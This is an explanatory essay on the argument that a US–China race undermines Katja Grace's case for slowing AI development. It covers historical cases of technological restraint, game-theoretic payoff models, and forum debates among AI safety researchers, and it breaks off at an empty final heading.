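# The US–China race objection to Katja Grace's case for slowing AI

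## What did Grace argue from forgone technologies, and why is AI said to be different?

The race objection to slowing artificial intelligence (AI) is that if a country restrains its own AI work, rivals that carry on will take the lead. In American debate, the rival is usually China. The objection is the main reply to an essay Katja Grace published in December 2022. Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project that studies questions such as when AI will reach various abilities and how likely it is to destroy humanity's future.

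Grace (2022) wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* mainly for people who already feared that outcome. Many of them had spent years trying to design a safe superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, while treating a slowdown as hopeless, which Grace called an error. She tentatively guessed that some effort to slow AI in the near term would be good, but said she could go either way and mostly wanted people to think about it.

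Grace uses "slowing" to mean reducing AI progress overall, for example through less funding; shifting effort from riskier work to safer work; or halting some kinds of system until researchers can be confident they are safe, which for some systems might mean never. These definitions don't specify who would slow down. One country or company could do so unilaterally while its rivals continue, or rivals could slow mutually, by treaty, through parallel rules or because each sees the danger. A precedent for one kind of slowing may not apply to the other.

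Grace used history to argue against the belief that technology follows a fixed path. The world, she wrote, "barely pursues any technologies". Many machines go unbuilt because they are useless, but she also listed technologies that she guessed were very valuable and that concerns about safety or ethics had drastically slowed. Her first example was medical research. By her account, the American drug regulator barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year. She also listed nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and genetic modification, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), new recreational drugs, and nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons.

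Grace argued that small obstacles can delay a valuable technology even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She took this as a sign that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose.

### The objection at its strongest

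Grace took her statement of the race objection from Scott Alexander, who gave reasons against slowing in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, an August 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. As she reports it, a campaign by people worried about AI safety would mostly slow the United States, while developers elsewhere would go fast. Whether the world survives would then depend on those developers' competence, and what kind of future it has would depend on their values. Within the industry, criticism would likewise discourage the friendliest and most careful companies and let reckless ones develop advanced AI first. Rivals might try to coordinate, but some countries are "large, scary, and hard to talk to".

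In the reading of his post on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Alexander grants that Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops and America's on nuclear power effectively stopped those industries. This makes the objection harder to answer with a list of forgone technologies, because if American regulation stopped AI as effectively as it stopped nuclear power, the objector would count that as the problem.

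The argument depends on whether AI is a strategic technology, one that gives a state or firm power over its rivals, so that each fears being without it. A country that refuses to clone people has little to fear from a neighbour that clones them, and one that refuses modified maize may pay somewhat more for animal feed. But if advanced AI will win battles, speed up every other kind of research, or allow its owner to fix particular values in control of the future, which Grace calls lock-in, then a country that abstains depends on the goodwill of whoever did not. Game theorists would call the result an arms race if building is each side's best choice whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the only stable outcome of a single round is that both build. Cloning and modified crops never put governments in that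 position, so governments' restraint with those technologies is weak evidence of what they would do in an arms race.

The argument that AI is different also has an economic version. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about AI and economic growth, notes that there have been few attempts to regulate technologies that could raise output tenfold, because few such technologies have existed. The nearest comparisons are early agriculture and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, and England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its industrial machinery abroad. Because England was trying to keep a useful technology from others, its failure doesn't show whether a society would decline to build a machine it believed deadly. But it does suggest that technology tends to get past one country's controls when the gains are large.

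Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher who has studied the history of technological restraint closely, found in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint has been more common than pessimists expect. But he was cautious about applying that history to AI. Countries have more often held back on their own when a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable product along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI has these features weakly or not at all. Grace conceded a similar point in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, where she said that slowing is probably easier before particular people stand to make piles of money the following year.

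The objection still depends on a strong claim about AI, and Alexander himself later made this point against people who invoke China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he asked who had "won" electricity, cars or computers. Some inventors got rich, but the balance of power hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, but when the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals just had slightly worse planes. Alexander thinks AI resembles the bomber unless it reaches a threshold at which it rapidly improves itself, in which case he thinks safety matters more than winning. He has also argued, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, that the safety rules then under discussion would add only about 1% to training costs. If AI is like electricity,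 there is no race of the feared kind and Grace's civilian examples are fair comparisons, but if it is like nuclear weapons, her argument has to rest mostly on the weapons in her list.

### The civilian examples

Grace's items differ a great deal in what a country gives up by holding back alone.

| Strategic value | Examples from Grace's list | Likely loss to a country that abstains alone |
|---|---|---|
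| Little | Strep A vaccine trials, human cloning, recreational drugs, early gene-splicing experiments | Health, income or scientific credit |
| Some | Modified crops, human genetic modification, nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering | Cheaper food or energy; in time, perhaps a more capable population |
| Weapons | Nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons | Security against attack or coercion |

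Gene splicing has little strategic value in this sense, but it is a useful case because the people who held back were competitors. Grace said in the interview that researchers in the 1970s were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, until some of them realised that the altered bacteria might spread from person to person. Scientists called for a moratorium and got one, though many colleagues opposed it. At the Asilomar conference they then agreed on precautions for each class of experiment and ruled out the most dangerous class. Laboratories that complied risked losing credit for a discovery, but they did not risk falling under the power of the laboratory that made it.

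Genetically modified crops show that a rich bloc can forgo a profitable technology for decades while its competitors use it, which is evidence against the idea that adoption is inevitable. In 2019 farmers planted about 190 million hectares of these crops worldwide, including more than 70 million in the United States but only a little over 100,000 in the European Union, nearly all of it in Spain. Europe's caution did not stop Brazil or Argentina from planting tens of millions of hectares, however, and Europe could live with its choice partly because its livestock farmers kept importing modified soybeans. A country that stopped developing advanced AI might likewise rent it from abroad, but it would lose access if the supplier found a reason to refuse.

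Genetically modified crops came up again in a long discussion of Grace's essay on the forum LessWrong. One commenter thought that the public had felt less strongly about the crops than it now does about climate change, and that governments had slowed the crops anyway. Someone replied that the difference was timing, because fossil fuels run through the whole economy and are costly to replace, whereas the crops were new and governments could restrict them without much immediate disruption. If that is right, AI gets harder to slow as more businesses come to depend on it. Another commenter said the world had also slowed fusion power and space travel. The response was that those fields had mostly lost their funding, which would be hard to bring about with AI.

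Human genetic modification is Grace's best civilian case. She argues that it would make countries more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, and she knows of no explicit agreement among them to hold back. China, which the race objection expects to go ahead regardless with AI, imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he edited human embryos that became babies. One weakness of the example is that no one has shown how to edit an embryo so that it grows into a markedly more capable adult, so governments have been declining a speculative advantage. Another is that the advantage would take a generation to arrive, whereas a government that fears a rival's AI is thinking about the next few years. The case shows that competitive value alone does not force countries to use a technology, but it doesn't show how they would respond to an urgent threat.

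### Reactors, bombs and germs

Nuclear technology belongs in two rows of the table, and a LessWrong commenter thought this made it a poor example. The commenter wrote that society had halted its productive use, while comparatively little hindered its destructive use. If AI were restricted in the same way, the world would lose many of the benefits and still get military systems that plan against human adversaries.

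This holds for the great powers but is too sweeping for other states. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and reports that they abandoned most of them. Their reasons varied. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, relied on American protection and gave up their programmes under American pressure. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which were rivals, built thousands of warheads. The countries whose restraint matters most for AI are in a similar rivalry.

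Grace called nuclear non-proliferation an impressive piece of coordination. Another commenter answered that it counts as a success only by a standard too low for AI. Five states had the bomb before the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, around four more have acquired it since, and the arsenals grew enormous. The world has survived this so far, but people who fear superintelligence see it as roughly like a bomb that would ignite the atmosphere, where even one builder is too many. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban modelled on non-proliferation, but a weaker one to Grace's position. She thinks that even a couple of years' delay might be worth a huge effort, since safety research, public opinion and geopolitics can all change in that time. A regime that only reduces the number of builders and slows them down would give her some of what she wants.

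Physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project did worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead after their calculations persuaded them that it would not. Another commenter found it very odd that Grace had discussed arms races through hypothetical payoff tables and left out the most obvious historical parallel. That is a fair criticism of that part of the essay, although Grace knew the period. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, cites a 2015 study of hers among work on the years from the discovery of fission to the first nuclear test. Elsewhere in the essay, she mentions that the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld results from publication to avoid helping Germany.

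The lesson of the wartime case is less clear than the commenter implied. Scientists who had thought seriously about a danger to everyone, including themselves, continued because they feared an enemy's bomb, which supports the race objection as a prediction of how people behave. But Germany had abandoned its own programme as early as 1942, as the newsletter Thoughts in Between points out, so for much of the project the Americans were racing a competitor that had dropped out. The case therefore also shows that countries can be wrong about whom they are racing.

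Biological weapons are the clearest case of a country giving up a weapon unilaterally. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited their development, production and stockpiling but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. The United States could take the risk of renouncing biological weapons because it kept its nuclear weapons, which could deter a biological attack. Grace partly concedes this when she wonders in passing whether biological weapons "just aren't useful". A state that gave up the most powerful AI might have no comparable substitute. The Soviet programme also shows the danger of agreeing to slow AI together under a treaty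 that nobody can check.

Sceptics also pointed to research on dangerous viruses. In an earlier LessWrong exchange, John Wentworth had asked why anyone should expect governments to help prevent dangerous AI when they had not banned gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Commenters on Grace's essay took up the question, and one noted that governments were funding this research even though it had few benefits and no politically powerful advocates, and a pandemic had just consumed years of public attention. AI has obvious benefits and very powerful advocates, so it should be harder to restrain. The example has since weakened, at least for the United States, because President Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

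A commenter replied at the time that the US government was already treating AI differently. It had begun a costly and unprecedented policy of denying China the chips used to train AI, and had done nothing on that scale about viruses. This answers the suggestion that governments will ignore AI out of inertia. But it is poor evidence that they will restrain themselves, because the chip controls slow a rival and leave American developers free to continue. A government that believed it was in a race would adopt such a policy. The commenter acknowledged that some of the likely reasons for the policy, such as AI's uses in national security, gave no cause for optimism about a global ban.

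### Caution without agreement

Grace disputes the picture of nations locked in contest by observing that, for many of the technologies on her list, "countries with fairly disparate cultures have converged on similar approaches to caution". She presents this as an impression and gives no count. She attributes the convergence to moral ideas, social pressure and self-interest that cross borders, so different countries can adopt similar rules without negotiating them. Governments everywhere, for example, have reason to dislike losing power to automated systems whose goals they cannot verify.

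Human genetic modification fits the claim well, but genetically modified crops don't, because Europe and the Americas made opposite choices about the same technology. The weapons cases support the claim only to a limited extent. Restraint over nuclear weapons has relied on a treaty, inspections, alliances and threats, and restraint over biological weapons broke down in secret despite a treaty.

Rivals have sometimes forgone a weapon, though, and Maas's Verfassungsblog essay gives examples that suit Grace's argument better than her own do. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological "death dust". Nobody built the 10-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller envisaged, which would have been some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It is hard to know why states held back. Maas reports that they sometimes judged a weapon unworkable, too expensive or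 redundant, and only in a few cases seem to have acted on real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. Death dust was of little use to a country with hydrogen bombs. Maas also thinks any survey of these cases probably undercounts them, because a weapon that nobody built leaves few records. Elsewhere he describes a longlist of about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint across all kinds of technology. Many still need analysis, so nobody can yet say how often rivals pass up something they believe would give them an advantage.

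Grace thinks weapons are the wrong comparison because, as she said in the Hear This Idea interview, it is clear what you are getting with nuclear weapons. A government that saw its rival decline to build them would be puzzled and would still want its own. If the United States visibly stopped building advanced AI, its rivals might conclude that the technology was dangerous to whoever built it and become more cautious. Biological weapons are the closest test of this, since a contagious germ can spread back to the country that released it, but the Soviet Union went on developing them for two more decades after the United States openly renounced them.

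## Why does Grace say that a race may be the wrong game?

Grace thinks AI may not be an arms race in the game-theoretic sense, even for purely selfish countries, and her essay tests the idea with three small games. In each, two players decide whether to build or refrain. Building lowers a player's payoff by one unit, and each player has ten units of "stuff" to lose.

### Three games

In the arms race, the players build weapons, and whoever ends the round better armed takes everything the other has. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second.

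| Arms race | B builds | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
| **A refrains** | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two players, A and B, each choose whether to build. A does better by building, whatever B does. If B builds, A loses one unit by building and ten by refraining. If B refrains, A can come out nine units ahead by building. B faces the same choice, so both build, and each loses a unit it would have kept if neither had built. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Grace describes an arms race as a series of such rounds. Even in this case, she thinks the players should look for a way out of the game.

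Grace's "suicide race" changes one rule so that everything is destroyed if anyone builds. Both players then lose their ten units, and a builder also loses what it put into building.

| Suicide race | B builds | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −11, −11 | −11, −10 |
| **A refrains** | −10, −11 | 0, 0 |

Refraining is now A's best choice whatever B does. If B builds, A is doomed anyway and would only waste a unit by building too. So for anyone who thinks powerful misaligned AI means near-certain death, a rival's project is no reason to start one. Grace compares this to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because almost nobody who knows what sand is wants to eat it. If AI were that dangerous, spreading good information might be most of what is needed to stop people from building it, though she allows that irrational people and people with unusual values would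 still be a problem.

Grace acknowledges that few people are that pessimistic, so in her "safety-or-suicide race" building brings only a 50% chance of doom. If the world survives, the players return to the arms race and the better armed side takes the other's stuff. Each payoff is halfway between the corresponding payoffs in the first two tables. For example, a player who builds alone has an even chance of gaining nine or losing eleven, which averages −1.

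| Safety-or-suicide race, 50% doom | B builds | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **A refrains** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

Here each player does best by matching the other. Building yields −6 rather than −10 if the other player builds, and refraining yields 0 rather than −1 if the other refrains. The game therefore has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither player gains by changing its choice alone: both build, or both refrain. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either could catch a hare alone. Both players prefer that neither builds, but a player who expects the other to build will build too.

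### How the best choice changes with the risk

Grace notes that very low odds of doom would turn this last game back into the arms race and very high odds would turn it into the suicide race. She didn't publish the points at which it changes, but simple arithmetic on her numbers gives them. Let *p* be P(doom), the probability that building ends in catastrophe for everyone. The expected payoffs are then:

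- a lone builder gets 9(1 − *p*) − 11*p*, or 9 − 20*p*
- each of two builders gets −1 − 10*p*
- a player who refrains while the other builds gets −10, through either conquest or extinction

If the rival refrains, building is better than refraining only if 9 − 20*p* is above zero, so *p* must be below 0.45. If the rival builds, building is better if −1 − 10*p* is above −10, so *p* must be below 0.9.

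| P(doom) | Best choice if the rival refrains | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Refrain | Build |
| Above 90% | Refrain | Refrain |

In the middle row, two countries that are both holding back have no reason to start building, but a country whose rival is certain to build does better by building too. Grace accepts this, writing that it doesn't necessarily make sense to do nothing and hope if you know that your opponent is mistaken about the game and racing anyway. She suggests combining restraint with talking to the opponent.

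How much a country must trust its rival before holding back depends on the risk. With Grace's payoffs and a 50% chance of doom, a country should build if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to build. At a 75% chance of doom, it should build only if it thinks that likelihood is above 80%. Mutual restraint can therefore be stable once both countries expect it, but it may never begin if neither trusts the other enough.

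Later models have a similar pattern. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), cooperation becomes more stable once countries think the costs of accelerating exceed the advantage of being first. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), states may face a race, a problem of trust or a stable mutual pause, depending largely on how costly they think losing control of AI would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post that credits Grace, also finds a Prisoner's Dilemma at low risk and a Stag Hunt at higher risk. The agreement shows that her result doesn't depend on her particular numbers, but the models can't establish which game the United States and China are in, because that depends on risks and costs nobody has measured.

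Grace says that her parameters are "made up", and the conclusion depends on them. She reports that the median machine learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. That is far below the 45% threshold for her payoffs, so at that risk AI would be an ordinary arms race and the objector would be right.

But her payoffs make extinction no worse than being conquered, and she notes that in reality extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the burden of doing the research. If extinction is ten times as bad as conquest, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%. Extinction has to be at least 17 times as bad as conquest for mutual restraint to be stable at a 5% risk. Many people would think it is even worse than that, since conquest leaves survivors who may recover. So on fairly ordinary values, even the researchers' estimates are compatible with a Stag Hunt.

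Treating extinction as worse doesn't change the 90% threshold. In Grace's game, doom is equally likely whether one side builds or both do, so a country whose rival is certain to build faces the same risk of extinction whatever it does. It can only affect whether it gets conquered if the world survives. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached the same conclusion with a more elaborate model, in which two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. A catastrophe would hit both players whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out of the decision, and rational players deploy even when they expect doing so to leave them worse off. Tan presents this as a model of a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default, whereas Abraham and colleagues model the period before a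 race starts.

The right model depends on whether a country can still influence its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. But they find that certainty implausible, and they argue that a country makes its opponent more likely to race by racing itself. If they are right, a model that treats the rival's decision as fixed leaves out one of the main drawbacks of building.

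### When the rival races anyway

Grace doesn't fully concede that racing is right even when the rival is determined to build powerful AI. She recounts a typical argument with friends, who say that if the other side will build it anyway, even a small chance of surviving makes it worth getting there first. She asks whether it would be better to work on safety, since that would help whoever wins. They answer that safety research would help only somewhat if the other side won, because the other side might not use it, and that the other side's values are probably worse. She is doubtful, because any humans with access to vast intelligence would probably have a similar chance of a good future. Her friends reply that the rival might be more foolish and lock in whatever poorly considered values it held at the time.

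To weigh these points together, Grace built a spreadsheet model. Each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and the one that invests more in capabilities is more likely to build AGI first. Each player's total safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's, called the safety spillover. The winner's identity and level of safety then determine the chances of various futures, from utopia to extinction. In a second version, players choose how fast to go, and the amount of safety work is fixed in advance.

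Grace gives an example that she thinks sounds like a clear case for racing. Unaligned AGI, meaning AGI that does not reliably pursue its makers' goals, has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. The rival puts all its effort into capabilities. If you do the same, you have a 50% chance of winning, but if you put everything into safety, you have none. Your safety work is half as useful to the rival as it is to you. If the rival wins, it has a 5% chance of spoiling a utopia that you would have achieved for certain, and if it locks in something mediocre, a 5% chance of choosing something actively bad. In her model, the best policy is still to put everything into safety.

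A reconstruction with simple numbers shows why. Utopia is worth 1 and extinction 0. Following Grace, a good mediocre future is worth 0.05 and a bad one −0.05. The reconstruction assumes that the remaining 86% of unaligned outcomes are utopias, that the rival might spoil those too, and that a side's total safety is the chance that its AI is aligned. If your side wins without any safety work, the result is worth 0.86 × 1 + 0.07 × 0.05, or about 0.864.

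| Winner | Total safety | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Your side | None | 0.864 |
| Rival | None | 0.818 |
| Rival | Half | 0.883 |
| Rival | Full | 0.948 |

Racing flat out gives an even chance of the outcomes in the first two rows, which average about 0.84. Choosing full safety means that the rival certainly wins, but with an AI that is half safe, an outcome valued at about 0.88. Giving up the chance to win lowers the value by only about 0.023, because the two sides' unsafe victories have such similar values. Making the rival's AI half safe adds about 0.065.

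This conclusion is quite sensitive to the assumptions. If the spillover falls below about 18%, racing flat out becomes better than full safety, though a mixture may be better than either. For example, if the chance of winning fell in a straight line as effort moved into safety, then at an 18% spillover an even split would yield about 0.855, against 0.84 for either extreme. With the spillover back at 50%, racing is better if the rival's chance of spoiling utopia is above 13% rather than 5%. But if the rival might spoil only the utopias that come from aligned AI, racing yields 0.863 and full safety 0.905, and almost any spillover is enough to favour safety.

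An American official who thinks a Chinese victory would probably mean permanent tyranny would put that risk far above 13%, so the example won't persuade everyone. But it shows that a determined rival isn't enough to justify racing. The objector also has to argue that the rival would be a much worse winner or would make little use of other people's safety work. Grace says these models "probably aren't very good". She claims only that they are better than the intuitions behind racing, and that it isn't obvious whether to go faster or slower.

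In her Hear This Idea interview, Grace said that even if a rival is going as fast as possible, it is "quite plausibly" in your interest to go as slowly as possible. She and the host also discussed sharing all safety research while keeping back work that would make AI more powerful. But she said a rival that learned how to align its AI might feel able to build it and take over the world, whereas one that didn't know how might be too frightened to try. The spreadsheet leaves this out because it holds the rival's choice fixed and counts all shared safety work as a benefit.

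### People can race without being in a race

Grace made the argument for a general audience in a 2023 Time essay, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. In a classic arms race, one side could in principle get ahead and win. With AI, she wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case rushing may cause a side to lose. She listed other factors that could affect whether racing makes sense, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger rises when more parties speed up.

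The effect of additional racers matters especially for unilateral slowing. Suppose that, unlike in the safety-or-suicide race, each project carries an independent 10% risk of doom, and that extinction is ten times as bad as conquest. A second project then raises the total risk from 10% to 19%. A country's expected loss is 20 units if it joins the race and 19 if it stays out, so it should stay out even though its rival is certain to build. An objector can reply that the risks aren't independent, because the first superintelligence may settle the outcome for both countries. A second project would then add danger mainly by rushing the first.

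Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. She also argued that if the incentives are those of an arms race, the players should leave the race by talking, making commitments and checking that others keep them. In her 2022 essay, she suggested that China could propose a mutual slowdown. In her *Time* essay, she also warned that the people building AI may have different interests from everyone else. Most of us have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but their researchers and investors might care a great deal.

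Grace (2025), in *Winning the power to lose*, distinguished winning control from getting a good outcome. A dog that escapes its owner onto the road has won control, but whether that is good for the dog depends on the traffic. She was writing about people who want to speed up AI and people who want to slow it down, and she limited the point to disputes in which both sides want the same outcome but disagree about what will happen. The point also applies to extinction, which neither Washington nor Beijing wants, but it applies less well to a future in which AI stays under control, since the two governments might want very different things from it.

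By 2026 many AI developers were saying that they were in a race, which made it harder to argue that they were not in one. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answered by separating what people are doing from what it is in their interests to do. Her example is a group of champions playing chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. However hard they play, the event is not a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and their strategy is badly mistaken. Likewise, many groups can be building AI very fast even if speed is not the best selfish move for any of them.

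The horses in the title are meant to make the distinction memorable. Several cities are each straining to pull a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can't decide whether to bring the biggest horse into its own town square just from the fact that other cities are pulling.

Grace uses the distinction to challenge two justifications for speed. One is that winning is so important that developers may expose other people to great harm. If someone wants to risk your family's lives to win a chess championship, she writes, it matters whether they are really in one. The other is that trying to coordinate is pointless because the other players are immovably committed to winning. Both justifications depend on the incentives being those of a race, and the fact that people are racing doesn't prove that they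 are.

The distinction works better against the second justification. If a rival is racing because it has misread its incentives, evidence or reassurance might change its mind, so there is reason to keep trying to persuade it. But in a Stag Hunt, a country's incentives depend partly on what its rival does. A country that sees its rival building, and can't persuade it to stop, may have good reason to build even if both began by mistake. The Trojan horse analogy leaves this out, because each city seems to risk only itself. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *AI as a Trojan horse race* objected that a rival's misaligned AI would not stay inside the rival's country.

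## How have critics and defenders answered her?

Much of the early criticism of Grace's essay came from people who shared her fear of AI. In the LessWrong discussion, several of them accepted that nobody has a reason to race towards a sufficiently deadly technology, but doubted that governments and companies see AI that way.

### What decision-makers think is at stake

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, thought most policymakers and AI researchers found the danger too speculative to outweigh the gains from rapid progress. He also thought that they valued those gains more, and that rival governments feared each other more, than Grace's payoffs suggest.

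Counting the gains from AI changes the results of the games considerably. In Grace's version, AI only moves wealth from one side to the other. Suppose instead that, if the world survives, building also brings each builder ten new units, as much as it already had. With her other numbers unchanged, a lone builder then comes out ahead whenever P(doom) is below 63%, compared with 45% before. If P(doom) is below 45%, each country would rather see both build than neither, so neither would want a treaty to stop.

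Shulman also described, without defending it, how some people in the industry justify racing. They think AI is less likely to turn on humanity than the Chinese Communist Party is to establish a permanent dictatorship if democracies give up AI unilaterally. He said Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made this sort of argument in public. People who hold this view can add that AI safety had caught on less in China than in liberal democracies, so a Chinese project might be more likely to cause an accident. Anyone who holds this view will consider losing the race far worse than Grace assumed.

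Scott Alexander tried to answer the fear of dictatorship in a 2023 essay for Astral Codex Ten. He argued that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled a superintelligence. He added that such a ruler would have so much wealth to share that today's quarrels over dividing it would hardly matter. Alexander admitted that this depends heavily on the ruler not being a sadist, but he thought Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all met that low bar. But a ruler might want obedience for its own sake, or impose an ideology that has nothing to do with scarcity, and a ruler nobody can overthrow has no need to correct a mistake. Alexander's argument gives some reason to think a Chinese victory would be less terrible than extinction, but less reason to think Americans should be indifferent to it.

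Shulman concluded that credible evidence of the risk matters more than almost anything else. He thought that if scientists and officials became convinced, governments might spend tens of billions of dollars on understanding how AI systems work, much as they subsidise chip factories. He warned that until then, campaigners who pretend to have more support than they do will choose the wrong policies.

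Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Shulman was overstating how much policymakers and voters liked AI. He said nobody knew what they wanted and their views were changing quickly. Habryka's evidence came from talking to Uber drivers and reading social media, which he called a terrible sample, but it suggested that many people already found the pace frightening. Shulman granted that the public was somewhat uneasy but thought this concern was weaker than concern about climate change or nuclear war, which has not stopped countries from burning fossil fuels or keeping nuclear arsenals. He recalled that President Obama had asked his scientific advisers about *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the danger from AI, and had concluded that the threat was not immediate.

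Public opinion has since moved in the direction Habryka expected. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In an October 2025 YouGov poll, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity someday. But Shulman's doubts were mainly about officials and experts, and a voter who wants AI to slow down may still not want China to lead.

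### A danger line that nobody can see

In Grace's games, players make a single choice between building AI and refraining. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that, in practice, a developer decides whether to make an AI that is 1% better than the current best. Most such steps bring benefits, perhaps prettier pictures or better protein-folding predictions, and kill nobody. At some point a step might be fatal, but nobody knows which one, and at the time it may look like a slightly better chatbot. In Grace's terms, the players may be in an ordinary arms race that becomes a suicide race without their noticing.

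This gives the most optimistic developer a lot of power. If 99 laboratories think the next step is too dangerous and one thinks it is safe, that one can take it unless somebody can stop it. Suppose each laboratory has a 2% chance of mistaking a fatal step for a safe one, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 18% with ten laboratories and 87% with a hundred. Real laboratories read much of the same research, so their errors are probably correlated. Even so, a slowdown that relies on everyone's judgement probably gets harder as the number of capable developers grows.

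One reader doubted the argument because it seemed to apply equally to nuclear power. If small steps are so hard to resist, campaigners should be able to rescue the industry by asking regulators to relax the rules by 1% at a time, which seemed absurd to the reader. Someone replied that a 1% change to a regulation takes about as much political effort as a 10% change, whereas AI laboratories make small improvements by default.

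The commenter who raised the problem thought stopping in time was possible and worth attempting, but not likely. Governments could set a limit well short of where they expect the danger to be, which would fit Grace's definition of slowing. But a wider margin means giving up more steps that would have been safe and profitable, so a rival would be more tempted to set its own limit further along. Another reader preferred to prepare now and slow down later, when extra time would be most useful. That would mean giving up less today, but someone would still have to recognise when to slow down.

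### Slowing the careful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, worried that slowing would mostly restrain the wrong developers. For example, if a public campaign led to limits on the computing power of companies that say they are building AGI, the limits might apply to the companies with safety teams but not to a company that dismissed talk of AGI and claimed only to make powerful tools.

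The strength of Shah's objection depends on the kind of slowing. A voluntary pause restrains only people who care enough to join it. A law that applies to everyone who uses more than a certain amount of computing power restrains careful and careless companies alike, whatever they call their products, but only within its jurisdiction. The objection to national regulation is therefore weak if the concern is careless American companies gaining on careful ones, but it remains serious if the concern is China gaining on the United States. Only slowing by both countries would address both concerns.

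Shah also worried about what would happen when a slowdown ended. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while developers held back from building the most powerful systems, so a later developer could make a larger jump in less time. AI researchers call this unused potential an overhang. As it grew, a country could gain more by breaking the agreement, which would make the pause more fragile. Slowing chip production and algorithm research as well would limit the overhang but require much broader controls.

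Shulman was sceptical that companies would slow down on their own. Most put hardly any resources into safety, so he thought it odd to expect them to give up highly profitable products when they wouldn't spend even a little of the profits on reducing the risk. Even at the few companies that took safety more seriously, he thought the most powerful people were keen to race, at least until the danger was close or governments were worried enough to coordinate a slowdown. A company that dropped out might also lose money, expertise and influence it could have used to make AI safer. He thought it more realistic to ask companies to let outsiders test their models or to fund research that could demonstrate the danger.

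Shulman also noted that OpenAI's charter had a provision for avoiding a race near the end. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise covers only rivals that OpenAI considers well-intentioned, so it doesn't address the careless or hostile developer that the race objection is about.

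Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, thought that caution and speed conflicted less than both sides assumed. He was replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, where peterhartree (2022) had shared the essay in *Katja Grace*. Brundage complained that Grace used "slowing" to cover too many different things. He would have kept the word for reducing how fast the abilities of AI systems improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. Companies can release systems more carefully, or agree on good practice with each other, without slowing AI in that sense. He thought they could do much more of both without seriously harming their interests, because safety work lacked good ideas and people more than time.

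Someone asked Brundage whether holding back products would slow research by reducing its funding. He replied that progress had depended more on cheaper computing and on investors willing to wait than on revenue from the most powerful models, though he warned that this might change. If he was right, a company could do a fair amount for safety without falling behind. That helps with the least demanding precautions, but the race objection is about demanding ones, such as leaving a powerful model unbuilt.

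### Staying ahead as common sense

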